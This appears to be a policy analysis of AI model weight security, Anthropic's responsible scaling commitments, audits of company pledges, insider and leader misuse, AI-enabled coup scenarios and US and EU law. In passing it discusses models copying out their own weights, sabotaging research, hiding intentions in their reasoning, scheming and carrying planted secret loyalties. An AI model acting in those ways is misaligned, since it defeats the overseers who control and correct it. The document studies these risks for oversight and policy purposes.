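Suppose, as an illustration and not an estimate of any company's risk, that there is a 1 percent chance each month that somebody steals a model's weights. The chance that the weights are still safe after a year is 0.99 to the twelfth power, or 88.6 percent, so the chance of theft is 11.4 percent. If better security cuts the monthly chance to 0.2 percent, the yearly chance falls to 2.4 percent.

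A company that stops training new models on the first day of that year changes neither figure, because the file is still there to steal. The order of the work does matter, though. Suppose the company needs six months to cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.2 percent a month.

| What the company does | Chance of losing the model within 12 months |
|---|---|
| Trains the model now and never improves security | 11.4% |
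| Trains the model now, then halts all further training | 11.4% |
| Trains the model now and finishes the security work after six months | 7.0% |
| Finishes the security work first, then trains the model | 1.2% |
| Already has the better security and trains the model now | 2.4% |

The fourth figure is low partly because the model exists for only half the year. Over the first twelve months of each model's life, the risk is 2.4 percent if the developer waits and 7.0 percent if it trains first, so waiting still removes about two-thirds of the risk.

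The calculation simplifies by treating each month as an independent draw with the same odds. A state team might succeed in its first weeks or never, and attackers would presumably try harder as a model became more valuable. A halt can also help indirectly by freeing people to work on security, as in the 30-person company that Painter described. It also prevents the company from creating a more dangerous model for someone to steal, which doesn't make theft less likely but keeps the potential harm from growing.

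### Approval before training

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an American regulator that would license frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Like METR, it raises the concern that somebody could steal a model before its release, and it argues that approval before training begins can protect against this.

A company planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) would apply to the regulator. Its application would describe the model and training schedule, and forecast the model's abilities at several checkpoints (versions saved during training). The regulator would use these forecasts to decide how much security the model needed. The company could then train or store the model only in data centres that could resist the corresponding class of attacker. Similar rules would cover employees' credentials and the code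 that works with the model. A company that overestimated the model's abilities would pay for unnecessary security, while one that underestimated them could have to pause training.

The table supports part of this argument. Approval before training can produce the fourth outcome instead of the third, which is a large improvement, but that improvement comes from the security requirement. A permit that made a company wait six months and then train with the same defences would not change the monthly risk. Approval for the next model also doesn't protect earlier ones still on the company's servers, unless the regulator inspects those too. The proposal partly addresses this by recommending regulation from early development until after release.

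The permit proposed in *Certified Safe* would work less well against foreign states, which the paper treats as the most serious threat. When the paper appeared, RAND had just concluded that nobody could build SL5, and the paper cites RAND's doubts that even heavy spending would stop the most capable states. A regulator that demanded SL5 would have had to refuse every application. If it accepted SL3 or SL4, perhaps for good reasons, it would be licensing companies to train models that a determined state could probably steal.

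Pausing in the middle of training also gives limited protection against theft. If the model turns out stronger than forecast, its latest checkpoint is already on the company's machines, where a thief could steal it. *Certified Safe* calls for a safety buffer, meaning protection against abilities somewhat beyond the forecast, but whether this is enough depends on whether the buffer is larger than the forecast error.

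The threshold of 10^26 operations may miss dangerous models as methods improve. A footnote in the proposal notes that a late-2023 model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights) outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. The regulator could make exceptions to the threshold for unusual smaller models. The proposal suggests that a government might begin by requiring approval before sale, then add approval before training once models become more attractive to thieves. That order may leave too little time to secure the models, because RAND found that some of the security measures take years.

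### What guarding the weights cannot prevent

A company could protect its weights perfectly and still lose much of its lead if someone stole the techniques that make its models better. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of theft. The techniques are in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and a thief may need only a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen. The thief would still have to pay for training, but could train a better model for the same money.

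They found 44 ways to steal such insights and proposed five levels of protection, modelled on SL1 to SL5. The main method is compartmentalisation, in which each person learns only what their own work requires. At the two highest levels, a company might have to work in isolated facilities and restrict remote work, travel and communication. Thiergart thought these practices would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Most recorded thefts and attempted thefts have involved this kind of knowledge, whereas the companies' security commitments have centred on the weights.

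Distillation can copy some of a model's ability without a break-in. Somebody with ordinary access asks the model a great many questions and trains another model on the answers. The copy is usually imperfect, and the original's weights stay with the developer, but gaining ability this way costs much less than developing it from scratch. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, describes a flaw that the security firm Xint reported in OpenAI's compaction, the process that condenses a long exchange so that a model can continue working on it. Xint's researchers could move reasoning traces, the working that a model produces on the way to an answer, from one model to another, which could have made distillation cheaper.

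RAND suggested limiting how many queries each account can make, though a copier can open many accounts. Holding back a release is more effective, because outsiders need to query a model to distil it. A commitment that binds only at release therefore protects against distillation for as long as the company delays the release, though it does very little against theft of the weights.

Open-weight models limit how long any of this protection lasts. The best of them trail the best closed models by some months, and once one of them has a given ability, nobody needs to steal a closed model to get it. If open models catch up in six months, the relevant risk in the example above is the risk over those six months, which is 5.9 percent at the weaker level of security and 1.2 percent at the stronger one. Security then only delays access to an ability, but the delay may still be valuable because defenders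 can use it to fix software flaws or prepare for a biological threat. It is most valuable for a company's newest model, which has abilities that open models have not yet matched.

Thiergart gave a different reason to keep investing in security if China catches up. When a company's rivals have equally good models, theft would harm it less, but sabotage becomes a greater threat. An attacker who can reach the weights may be able to damage them or secretly corrupt the training of the next model, and a company that is using AI to speed up its own research might never make up the lost time.

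Some developers reason that publishing a model adds little danger if similar models are already available. Bengio and colleagues point out that each such release can look acceptable while the series raises the risk a great deal. The same reasoning could weaken security commitments if each company decides its model is not worth guarding because a nearly equal one is already public.

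## 2025: the first safeguards triggered, and whether promises were kept

Anthropic raised its safeguards under its own policy for the first time in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The policy required the company to move from its second safety level, ASL-2, to ASL-3 unless it could show that a new model was far enough below certain capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company could no longer rule out the need for the higher level.

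A model would cross the threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education, such as an undergraduate degree, to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, fell short of this, but it had improved on tasks that stand in for parts of weapons work, so Anthropic began preparing stronger protections for its next frontier model. Opus 4 then did clearly better, notably on tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers reported that its behaviour was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before.

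None of this proved that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Since October 2024, however, Anthropic had committed to treating a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could make a good case that the model was safely below it. The company could therefore protect Opus 4 before settling whether the model was dangerous. Even a well-resourced randomised trial did not settle that question, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

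If the ASL-3 safeguards had not been ready, Anthropic could have used interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights in a purpose-built isolated network. It would also have had to pause pre-training of any model at least as capable. To resume, it would have needed only the security half of the standard, even if its protections against misuse by customers were unfinished. This follows METR's reasoning that security has to come before training. But Anthropic activated the standard at launch, after the weights had existed for some time, so outsiders cannot tell how well protected they were during training.

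### The security standard and the attackers it covers

The customer-facing half of ASL-3 relies on separate models that read requests and answers and block dangerous material, at first only about biological weapons. These filters cannot stop someone who steals the model, so Anthropic also needed the security half.

That half required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The company had to map the likely attacks, adopt controls in line with established security frameworks, plan audits, and document how a model would meet the same criteria on a partner's machines. It expected this to take roughly 5 to 10 percent of its staff. At activation it reported 5.2 percent, including people in "security-adjacent" roles.

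Anthropic said it had added more than 100 controls and described a few of them. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Staff computers run only approved software. Changes to the most sensitive code need extra review. The company acknowledged that most of this is good practice at any security-conscious company.

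Anthropic changed the list of attackers on 14 May, shortly before it activated the standard. In the March version, it had promised to guard against most insider risk, except that from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The May version divided insiders by whether they had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights.

| Attacker | March 2025 version | May 2025 version |
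|---|---|---|
| Activist hackers, criminals, terrorists, corporate espionage teams | Covered | Covered |
| States using broad methods not aimed at Anthropic | Covered | Covered |
| States that target Anthropic specifically | Not covered | Not covered |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources | Not covered | Not covered |
| Employees without access to systems that process the weights | Covered | Covered |
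| Employees who have such access or can request it | Mostly covered | Not covered |
| Insiders working for a state | Only the most sophisticated excluded | Not covered |

On its website, Anthropic called this "a minor revision" to a footnote. It explained in the policy's changelog that the weapons danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak (a method that reliably gets past all of a model's safeguards) was more likely to lead to this than theft, and added that few employees could steal a model. For the other threshold that required ASL-3 security, automating the work of a junior AI researcher, the company was worried about sabotage by the model, not theft.

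The first reason is only partly convincing. A single employee could give everyone an unguarded model by publishing the weights, and the employees now outside the standard are the ones best placed to do so. As Anthropic said, there are few of them, and the two-person rule still applies to them. The company therefore still guards against them, but it no longer promises that this protection will be good enough. RAND's SL3, despite the similar name, does cover insiders.

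### Why slowing a copy helps

Anthropic singled out its egress bandwidth controls as unusual and experimental. These controls limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. RAND had recommended such limits for SL4 because of the size of the weights file.

This helps more when the limit is close to ordinary use. Suppose, with invented figures, that the weights take up one terabyte, the secure systems are allowed to send out 100 gigabytes a day, and ordinary work uses 90. A thief who wants to stay unnoticed can take only the remaining 10 gigabytes a day, and needs 100 days. A thief who uses the whole allowance finishes in ten days, but other people's work stops and somebody investigates. If the company cuts the limit to 95 gigabytes, ordinary work continues and the careful thief needs 200 days.

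The intruder has to avoid every other alarm during that time. Anthropic stressed that the limit could work even against someone who had broken through most of its other defences. The limit also slows a model that tries to copy out its own weights.

A company has to know what normally leaves its systems, and why, before it can set a tight limit. Anthropic said working this out had already improved its ability to detect intruders. But it called the controls "preliminary" and expected the limits to become low enough to make an undetected theft very difficult only "over time". It also said it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

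A thief can get around such limits by storing each number in the weights less precisely, which makes the file smaller and the model somewhat worse. At a quarter of the size, the careful thief in the example needs 25 days instead of 100. The limits also don't stop someone who has physical access to the machine and doesn't need the network.

### Are the weights safe at the cloud provider?

Anthropic also sells Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that this probably put the company in breach of its own policy. He reasoned that weights can be no safer than the company that hosts them, and that Claude was available in so many of the providers' regions that copies of the weights had to be in many ordinary data centres.

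The ASL-3 standard covers corporate espionage teams, and he saw no reason to exempt teams at the cloud providers. If a senior executive at a provider ordered a theft, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. It could, for instance, alter the access logs or have the weights sent to a different machine. A competent team with physical access to a computer can extract data from its memory without much difficulty. Anthropic had itself published a paper on protections that would make this much harder, but most of them were not yet standard in data centres.

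Habryka did not think Anthropic had been especially reckless. He estimated about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three providers had a team capable of this, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. In a postscript, he said he also suspected, with little confidence, that outside attackers could get into Microsoft's data centres.

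Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including the cloud, without exception. He could not discuss particular partnerships. His account agrees with the May report, in which Anthropic required outside hosts to have equivalent controls, including insider threat protections, audit logs and access approval. Clinton then told Habryka by email that the May change on sophisticated insiders dealt with his objection.

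The two replies are compatible only if a cloud provider's own privileged staff count as "insiders". The protections would then apply in the provider's data centres, but Anthropic would not be promising that they could stop the provider. Karnofsky read the policy this way in the discussion. He cited the definition of insider threats from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and said the hard part was the same for anybody with authorised access. He also doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft.

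Habryka had asked 5 to 15 people, many with some background in security, and none had understood "insider" to include a cloud company's employees. He thought Karnofsky's reading would enlarge the excluded group from perhaps 50–100 people to 2,000 or 3,000. Karnofsky answered that nowhere near thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka pointed out that the footnote refers to people with access to "systems that process model weights", a much larger group.

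The wording supports Habryka, because Anthropic attached the footnote about insiders to the words "internal employees" and dealt with partners' data centres under a separate heading. Karnofsky has the better argument about the danger. At this level of model ability, he was concerned about individual terrorists and small groups, and an executive who stole Claude for commercial reasons would have no interest in passing it to them. So Anthropic may well have broken the promise as most readers understood it without adding much to the risk the promise was meant to reduce.

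Nobody outside Anthropic could settle either question. Under the policy, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying it out, decided what an ambiguous passage meant. Anthropic had promised a yearly outside review, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. Karnofsky said he would press for clearer wording in the next version. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Its recommendations to the whole industry for models at this level include precautions against "opportunistic theft", a phrase close to the one it had used for ASL-2.

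### What the commitment did inside Anthropic

Anthropic's staff had also disagreed about what they were promising. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some believed that ASL-3 meant stopping even a technically skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others believed the standard did not cover such employees. Karnofsky thought the stricter reading was unrealistic in the time available, but that the company probably met the looser one even without its egress controls.

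This finding fits poorly with the idea of the commitment as a forcing function. The commitment did increase the company's security effort, but much of the increase went into a few measures, above all the egress controls. If he is right, these controls, the company's most distinctive measure, were unnecessary for keeping its promise in the weaker sense and insufficient for keeping it in the stronger sense. He still considered them a reasonable bet, though he worried that more general, "unsexy" security work had suffered.

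He was more positive about the other half of ASL-3. Making Claude resistant to jailbreaks on weapons questions needed help from many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared goal. He concluded from the comparison that a public commitment works best when the target is ambitious but achievable, whereas in security Anthropic had one target that was too easy and one that was too hard. He also thought it was useful to have to publish an account of the safeguards, because staff who later wanted to loosen one often remarked that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

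### Two audits of published promises

In October 2024 Anthropic listed several ways it had not met the literal requirements of its first policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area had not been designed to show the sixfold safety margin. The company judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. In its new policy it extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin, which removed two of the three requirements it had missed.

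Security is harder to check because companies have good reasons to keep it secret. Two audits in 2025 tried to check it using public documents.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed eight pledges to the American government, 15 of them in 2023. None of the pledges depended on a threshold. One was to protect "proprietary and unreleased" model weights. The researchers divided the pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them from what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76 percent. The whole team discussed the rest.

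Companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, and Apple scored lowest, at 13. Companies did worst on weight security out of the eight pledges. That pledge had three criteria: whether the company described its security practices for weights, whether it had a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limited access to the staff who needed it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two, and eleven companies met none. Only Anthropic mentioned an insider-threat programme.

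The paper gives two different averages for this pledge, 17 percent in its summary and 22.9 percent in its results. Only the lower one fits the scores. Three companies met two questions each, Amazon and Google met one each, and the other companies met none, for a total of 8 out of 48, or 16.7 percent.

Some of the zeros mean very little because, as Wang and colleagues noted, the weight security pledge hardly suits companies that mostly do not develop models. The watermarking pledge had the highest average score, 92 percent, but companies that made no audio or image models automatically received full marks on it. The two averages therefore exaggerate the contrast between watermarking and weight security.

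In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored the twelve published frontier safety policies, including Anthropic's May 2025 version. They took their standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each policy received a score from 0 (no mention) to 100 (exemplary) on each of 65 weighted criteria, with less credit for "we may" than for "we will". One researcher first scored most of the criteria, another scored the rest, and two more reviewed all the scores.

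Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The standard was deliberately demanding, so the differences between companies are more informative than the low scores. A company that copied its competitors' best passage on each point would have scored 54 percent.

On containment measures, meaning security against theft and self-exfiltration, the scores varied more than on any other kind of safeguard. Amazon had the highest, 74 percent, for almost three pages of detail that went down to particular encryption standards. Five companies appear in both audits with a stated or deducible score on weights:

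| Company | White House pledge on weight security (documents to December 2024) | Containment measures in the frontier safety policy |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 33% | 74% |
| Microsoft | 67% | 49% |
| Anthropic | 67% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 40% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% |

Amazon's jump is mostly due to which documents the researchers read, since Amazon published its policy after Wang and colleagues had stopped collecting them. xAI and Naver, which had not signed the White House pledges, scored 0 on containment measures.

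Stelling and colleagues also scored how clearly each company stated its target level of security, and the ranking was quite different. G42 scored 90 percent, Google DeepMind and Meta 75, and OpenAI only 10. (SaferAI had helped G42 write its policy, as the paper discloses.) Meta had explained fairly well how secure its most dangerous models should be but said almost nothing about how it would achieve that. Amazon scored 50 percent for evidence that its measures would reach the target; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 25, and the other eight companies 10 or less. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described any substantial outside check, and they scored 25 percent each.

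### What a score from documents cannot show

A company with good security can still get a low score. Anthropic lost marks on containment because its policy described ASL-3 only in terms of outcomes, although it had published a separate report on its new controls in the same month as the policy. Stelling and colleagues scored only the policies, partly to avoid favouring companies that publish a lot. Wang and colleagues pointed out that most of the White House pledges did not require companies to publish anything about how they kept them.

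A company with bad security can also score well. xAI promised in its policy to share its test results, then released its model Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. Amazon's policy sets encryption standards, but that doesn't show whether its engineers apply them to every copy of the weights. Companies also earned credit in the audits for having a process, regardless of its quality, so a threshold set far too high could earn the same marks as a sensible one.

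Neither audit could have settled the argument about the cloud providers, which depends on contracts, access logs and the layout of particular data centres. Wang and colleagues proposed that companies should report publicly, six months after making a pledge, on what they had done to keep it, and that outsiders should be able to verify the report. Anthropic's ASL-3 report partly meets the first proposal. For the second, it mentions audits and attack exercises by outside specialists but gives few of their findings, so readers have to trust the company on the rest.

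## 2025 to 2026: misuse by the developer itself, and the laws that reach internal use

Developers don't want to lose their models, so they have their own reasons to keep promises about theft. Promises about misuse inside the company are harder to rely on, because the people who might misuse the model also write the promises, run the tests and interpret the results.

Developers also have the most dangerous versions of their models, including the helpful-only ones. A developer has a record of its customers' misuse, but nobody outside the developer has a record of its own.

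Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and what the company does next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. The board and the Trust must approve the assessment only if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers are creating anyway.

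### Rogue employees, careless companies and leaders who want power

Internal misuse covers several problems, and a conditional commitment helps far more with some than with others.

Delaney and colleagues warn that a rogue employee, acting against the company's wishes, could use the model to make a weapon or attack computer systems, copy the weights, or sabotage the company's research, for instance by corrupting the data that will train the next model. A commitment can do a lot of good here, because the company's leaders control the systems involved and want to prevent all of this. They can promise that no employee will use a new model until the company has limited access to it, started logging every exchange and required a second person's approval for sensitive actions.

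The defence still depends on how strong the controls are. Anthropic originally said it left sophisticated insiders out of ASL-3 because they added little to the danger. In its February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, it gave another reason, that protecting against them needs security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". The second reason is less reassuring, because it would still hold if the models became dangerous enough to need the protection.

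A company can also cause harm through haste or carelessness. If a competitor is close behind, it might skip a test or give a model access to sensitive systems before the monitoring is ready. Conditional commitments suit this problem because they set the checks before the company is under pressure, but somebody has to notice when a check fails. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic accidentally trained models against their own chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, at least twice. Developers read this reasoning to spot bad intentions, and penalising a model for what it writes there may teach it to hide them. The mistakes affected three models, including Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said it was uncertain how much the Mythos mistake had changed that model's reasoning in general.

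Leaders who want power for themselves are the hardest to restrain, because they can raise a threshold, accept a weak test or grant an exception, and may be able to dismiss anyone who objects. A commitment alone cannot stop them, but it can make their task harder if the company builds the required controls early, while its leaders still have good intentions. Staff who know why the controls exist will then see any later attempt to remove them.

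### How a few people could use a model to take power

The fullest account of this danger is *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, April 2025), published by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The paper argues that a company could use its own models to speed up AI research and pull far ahead without anybody outside noticing.

The argument rests partly on a calculation of how much an internal model could speed up research. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold each year. If an internal model raised this to ninefold, the company would make two normal years' gains in one year, since nine is three times three. Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles the speed. Tripling the speed would produce three normal years' gains in one year, which is a 27-fold gain.

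Each improved model could then help build the next one. Because the gains come from software, the company would not need many more chips or data centres, the signs outsiders usually watch for.

Stix and colleagues then imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to the company's next model. The group may start with harmless aims and drift away from them. The model writes persuasive material for the group, finds people's psychological weak points and plans complicated schemes. Unlike most corporate abuse, this needs few helpers and leaves little trace. In the extreme case, the group attempts a coup, perhaps by hacking into automated military systems or developing weapons in secret.

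Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), on which Stix and colleagues draw, explains why AI matters so much here. A coup has always needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse or inform on the others. AI systems could replace those people. Three conditions would make this easier:

- The systems are loyal to particular leaders and not to the law or an institution.
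- Somebody has trained a secret loyalty into them that ordinary testing doesn't reveal.
- A small group has exclusive access to the strongest abilities, for instance in hacking or weapons design.

Secret loyalties are a particular problem for conditional commitments because most capability thresholds concern what a model can do. A model with a hidden loyalty could have the abilities the company expected, pass through the right safeguards and still serve the wrong person. One engineer with access to the training process might be able to plant such a loyalty.

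These scenarios are speculative. They assume models that are better than the best human experts at political persuasion, military command and hacking, and nobody has reported an attempt. There is better evidence for the speed-up. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with Mythos Preview. That doesn't mean research went four times as fast. Anthropic says in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

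While a company's leaders rely on hundreds of researchers, any of those researchers might notice that something is wrong and speak up. If models take over most of the research, fewer people will be there to notice, and they will understand less of what the models are doing.

### Apollo's proposal for a board that can say no

Stix and colleagues want companies to apply their frontier safety policies before internal use, not only before release. They propose that a team of company staff test each new model, above all for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals of its own. The team would report to a separate oversight board, which would decide whether staff may use the model.

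If the board agreed, it would write an internal usage policy saying who may use the model and for what. A security research team might get full access and a sales team none. Software would track use, flag unusual patterns and lock out anyone who broke the rules, and the board could order audits. Some of these ideas come from practices in other dangerous industries, such as two-person control of nuclear weapons. Stix and colleagues also recommend security at RAND's SL4 or higher by the time internal models can replace a top AI researcher. They suggest "coup evaluations", tests of whether a model could and would help someone seize power, but leave their design to future research.

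The proposal's effectiveness depends on the board's independence. The members could be outside experts chosen by the company, which might also be able to overrule or replace them. Stix and colleagues acknowledge this and cite OpenAI, whose board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

Alternatively, the members could come from a government agency. A company would find such a board harder to ignore, but the board would put officials close to a powerful model, and *AI-Enabled Coups* considers coups by heads of state as well as by company executives. An official who wanted power would be a poor overseer. A mixed board whose members neither the company nor the government could dismiss alone might be safer, but would probably be slower.

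### What Anthropic recommends and what it promises

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has contained two lists of safeguards. The first covers what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The second covers what it recommends for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

The industry list sets an unusually strong standard for insider misuse, which applies once models can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams. A developer should then be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require a usage policy for staff and controls that stop anyone, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around it. The developer must also account for internal tools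 that have fewer restrictions than its products, and for the possibility that someone secretly modifies a model.

This recommendation treats the chief executive as a possible threat, which few companies' policies do. Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold is more modest. Its main measure against insiders is an "eyes on everything" goal, under which the company will keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that conflicts with the public document describing how its models should behave.

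| | Industry recommendation | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Insiders get no significant help in causing a catastrophe | The company notices suspicious behaviour |
| Main method | Restrict access and use, backed by monitoring | Log critical development work and search the logs with AI |
| Senior leaders | Names the chief executive | Covers "insiders" without naming leaders |
| Strength | Anthropic will not follow it unilaterally | Anthropic expects to achieve it whatever competitors do |

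Logs are useful against a rogue employee, who has to fear that a manager will read them, but less useful against the managers themselves. Anthropic's plan leaves open who would act on an alert about its most senior staff, and whether those staff could switch the monitoring off. The monitoring can also have security flaws. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, who works at METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could then fix them, which is a reason for letting outsiders test these systems.

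Other parts of the policy constrain leaders somewhat. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on these reports. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must be able to receive it directly. The policy has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of a risk report, the document in which Anthropic periodically assesses its models' dangers. The Trust must also approve the reviewers.

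The threshold may also come rather late. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the overall pace of AI progress. Before then, a leadership group could already have the kind of hidden lead that Stix and colleagues describe. Anthropic says that earlier thresholds with milder requirements might be sensible, but has not set any for insiders.

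### California: companies must keep the promises they write

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, gives outsiders some power over these promises. It covers frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Such a company must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it "extensively internally". It must also explain how the company protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, and how it manages the catastrophic risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

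As Delaney and colleagues point out, the law sets no minimum standard for any of this. A company could describe weak protections and still comply. California cannot halt a training run on the grounds that a model is dangerous, but the state's attorney general can sue a company that ignores a pause promised in its own framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), credits the law with making developers legally accountable to their own commitments, but considers transparency alone insufficient.

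The accountability has limits. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies may write vaguer promises when those promises are binding, because vague promises are harder to break. Anthropic says that it deals with legal requirements in separate documents where they differ from its own policy, so California may not be able to enforce the policy's more ambitious language.

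A model that never leaves the company also gets less public scrutiny. The law requires a public report only when a company deploys a model, which it defines as making the model available to a third party. For internal use, the company sends a confidential summary of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. An earlier version of the bill would have made those assessments public. The California Assembly's analysis lists dropping that requirement among the changes made before the bill passed, along with reducing the maximum penalty from $10 million and removing whistleblower protection for contractors.

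The law's definitions leave out much of the danger that Apollo described. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the model must either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. If an executive closely directed a model in a cyberattack, or used it to manipulate voters, the model's conduct would probably not qualify.

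The law has a similar gap for theft. A company must report the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a state copied an unreleased model and used it quietly for years, this law would not require the developer to tell anyone. But if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring outside a test, the developer must report it even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

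### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a stronger rule. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) describes a ban on deploying models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Such a ban would have let the state object to a model even if its developer had kept its promises. Morrison Foerster's summary of the amended act, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, mentions no such ban. The amended act requires the same ten-part framework as California.

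Companies must report a serious incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further reporting rules, so the requirements could become stricter without another act. New York's act itself, unlike California's, does not protect whistleblowers.

New York also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which covers matters such as the company's addresses, owners and contacts. This requirement resembles a licence, but the state cannot refuse a filing on the grounds that the model is dangerous. It can fine a company that doesn't file $1,000 a day, plus any fees it owes.

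Illinois's Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026 and taking effect at the start of 2027, is broadly similar to the other two laws but adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits. An auditor could find out whether a company keeps its promises about internal use without waiting for an incident or a whistleblower.

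The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. A code of practice, written with extensive input from AI companies, explains one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply in another way.

The code goes into more detail on internal use than the American laws do. According to Delaney and colleagues, signatories must tell the EU's AI Office how they use a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and describe all their security measures. They must protect against insider threats, including models that copy their own weights out or sabotage the company. They must also justify accepting a model's remaining risks. It is less clear how far the Act itself covers internal use, because the text doesn't explicitly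 include it.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer trying to satisfy both the code and SB 53. The developer starts assessing risks when pre-training begins. It runs light tests each time effective compute doubles, and also before giving new teams access or giving the model new tools. It continues development or use only if it judges the risk acceptable. One example threshold is a model that can carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own, and the developer must have SL3 security before developing such a model.

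This comes close to a full conditional commitment on internal use. But METR wrote the thresholds, since the code doesn't prescribe them, and the developer still judges whether a risk is acceptable. The example developer also finishes its full report only before putting a model on the market, so it might never finish one for a model it uses only internally.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
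|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | In force since January 2026 | Enforcement from January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines possible from August 2026 |
| Internal use | Framework, and confidential summaries of risk assessments | Framework, and confidential summaries of risk assessments | Account of how the developer uses its models |
| Weight security | Company describes its protection of unreleased weights | Company describes its protection of unreleased weights | Protection against insiders and self-exfiltration |
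| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | None, unless the company's own framework promises to stop | None, unless the company's own framework promises to stop | Commission can ask a company to withdraw it from the EU market |

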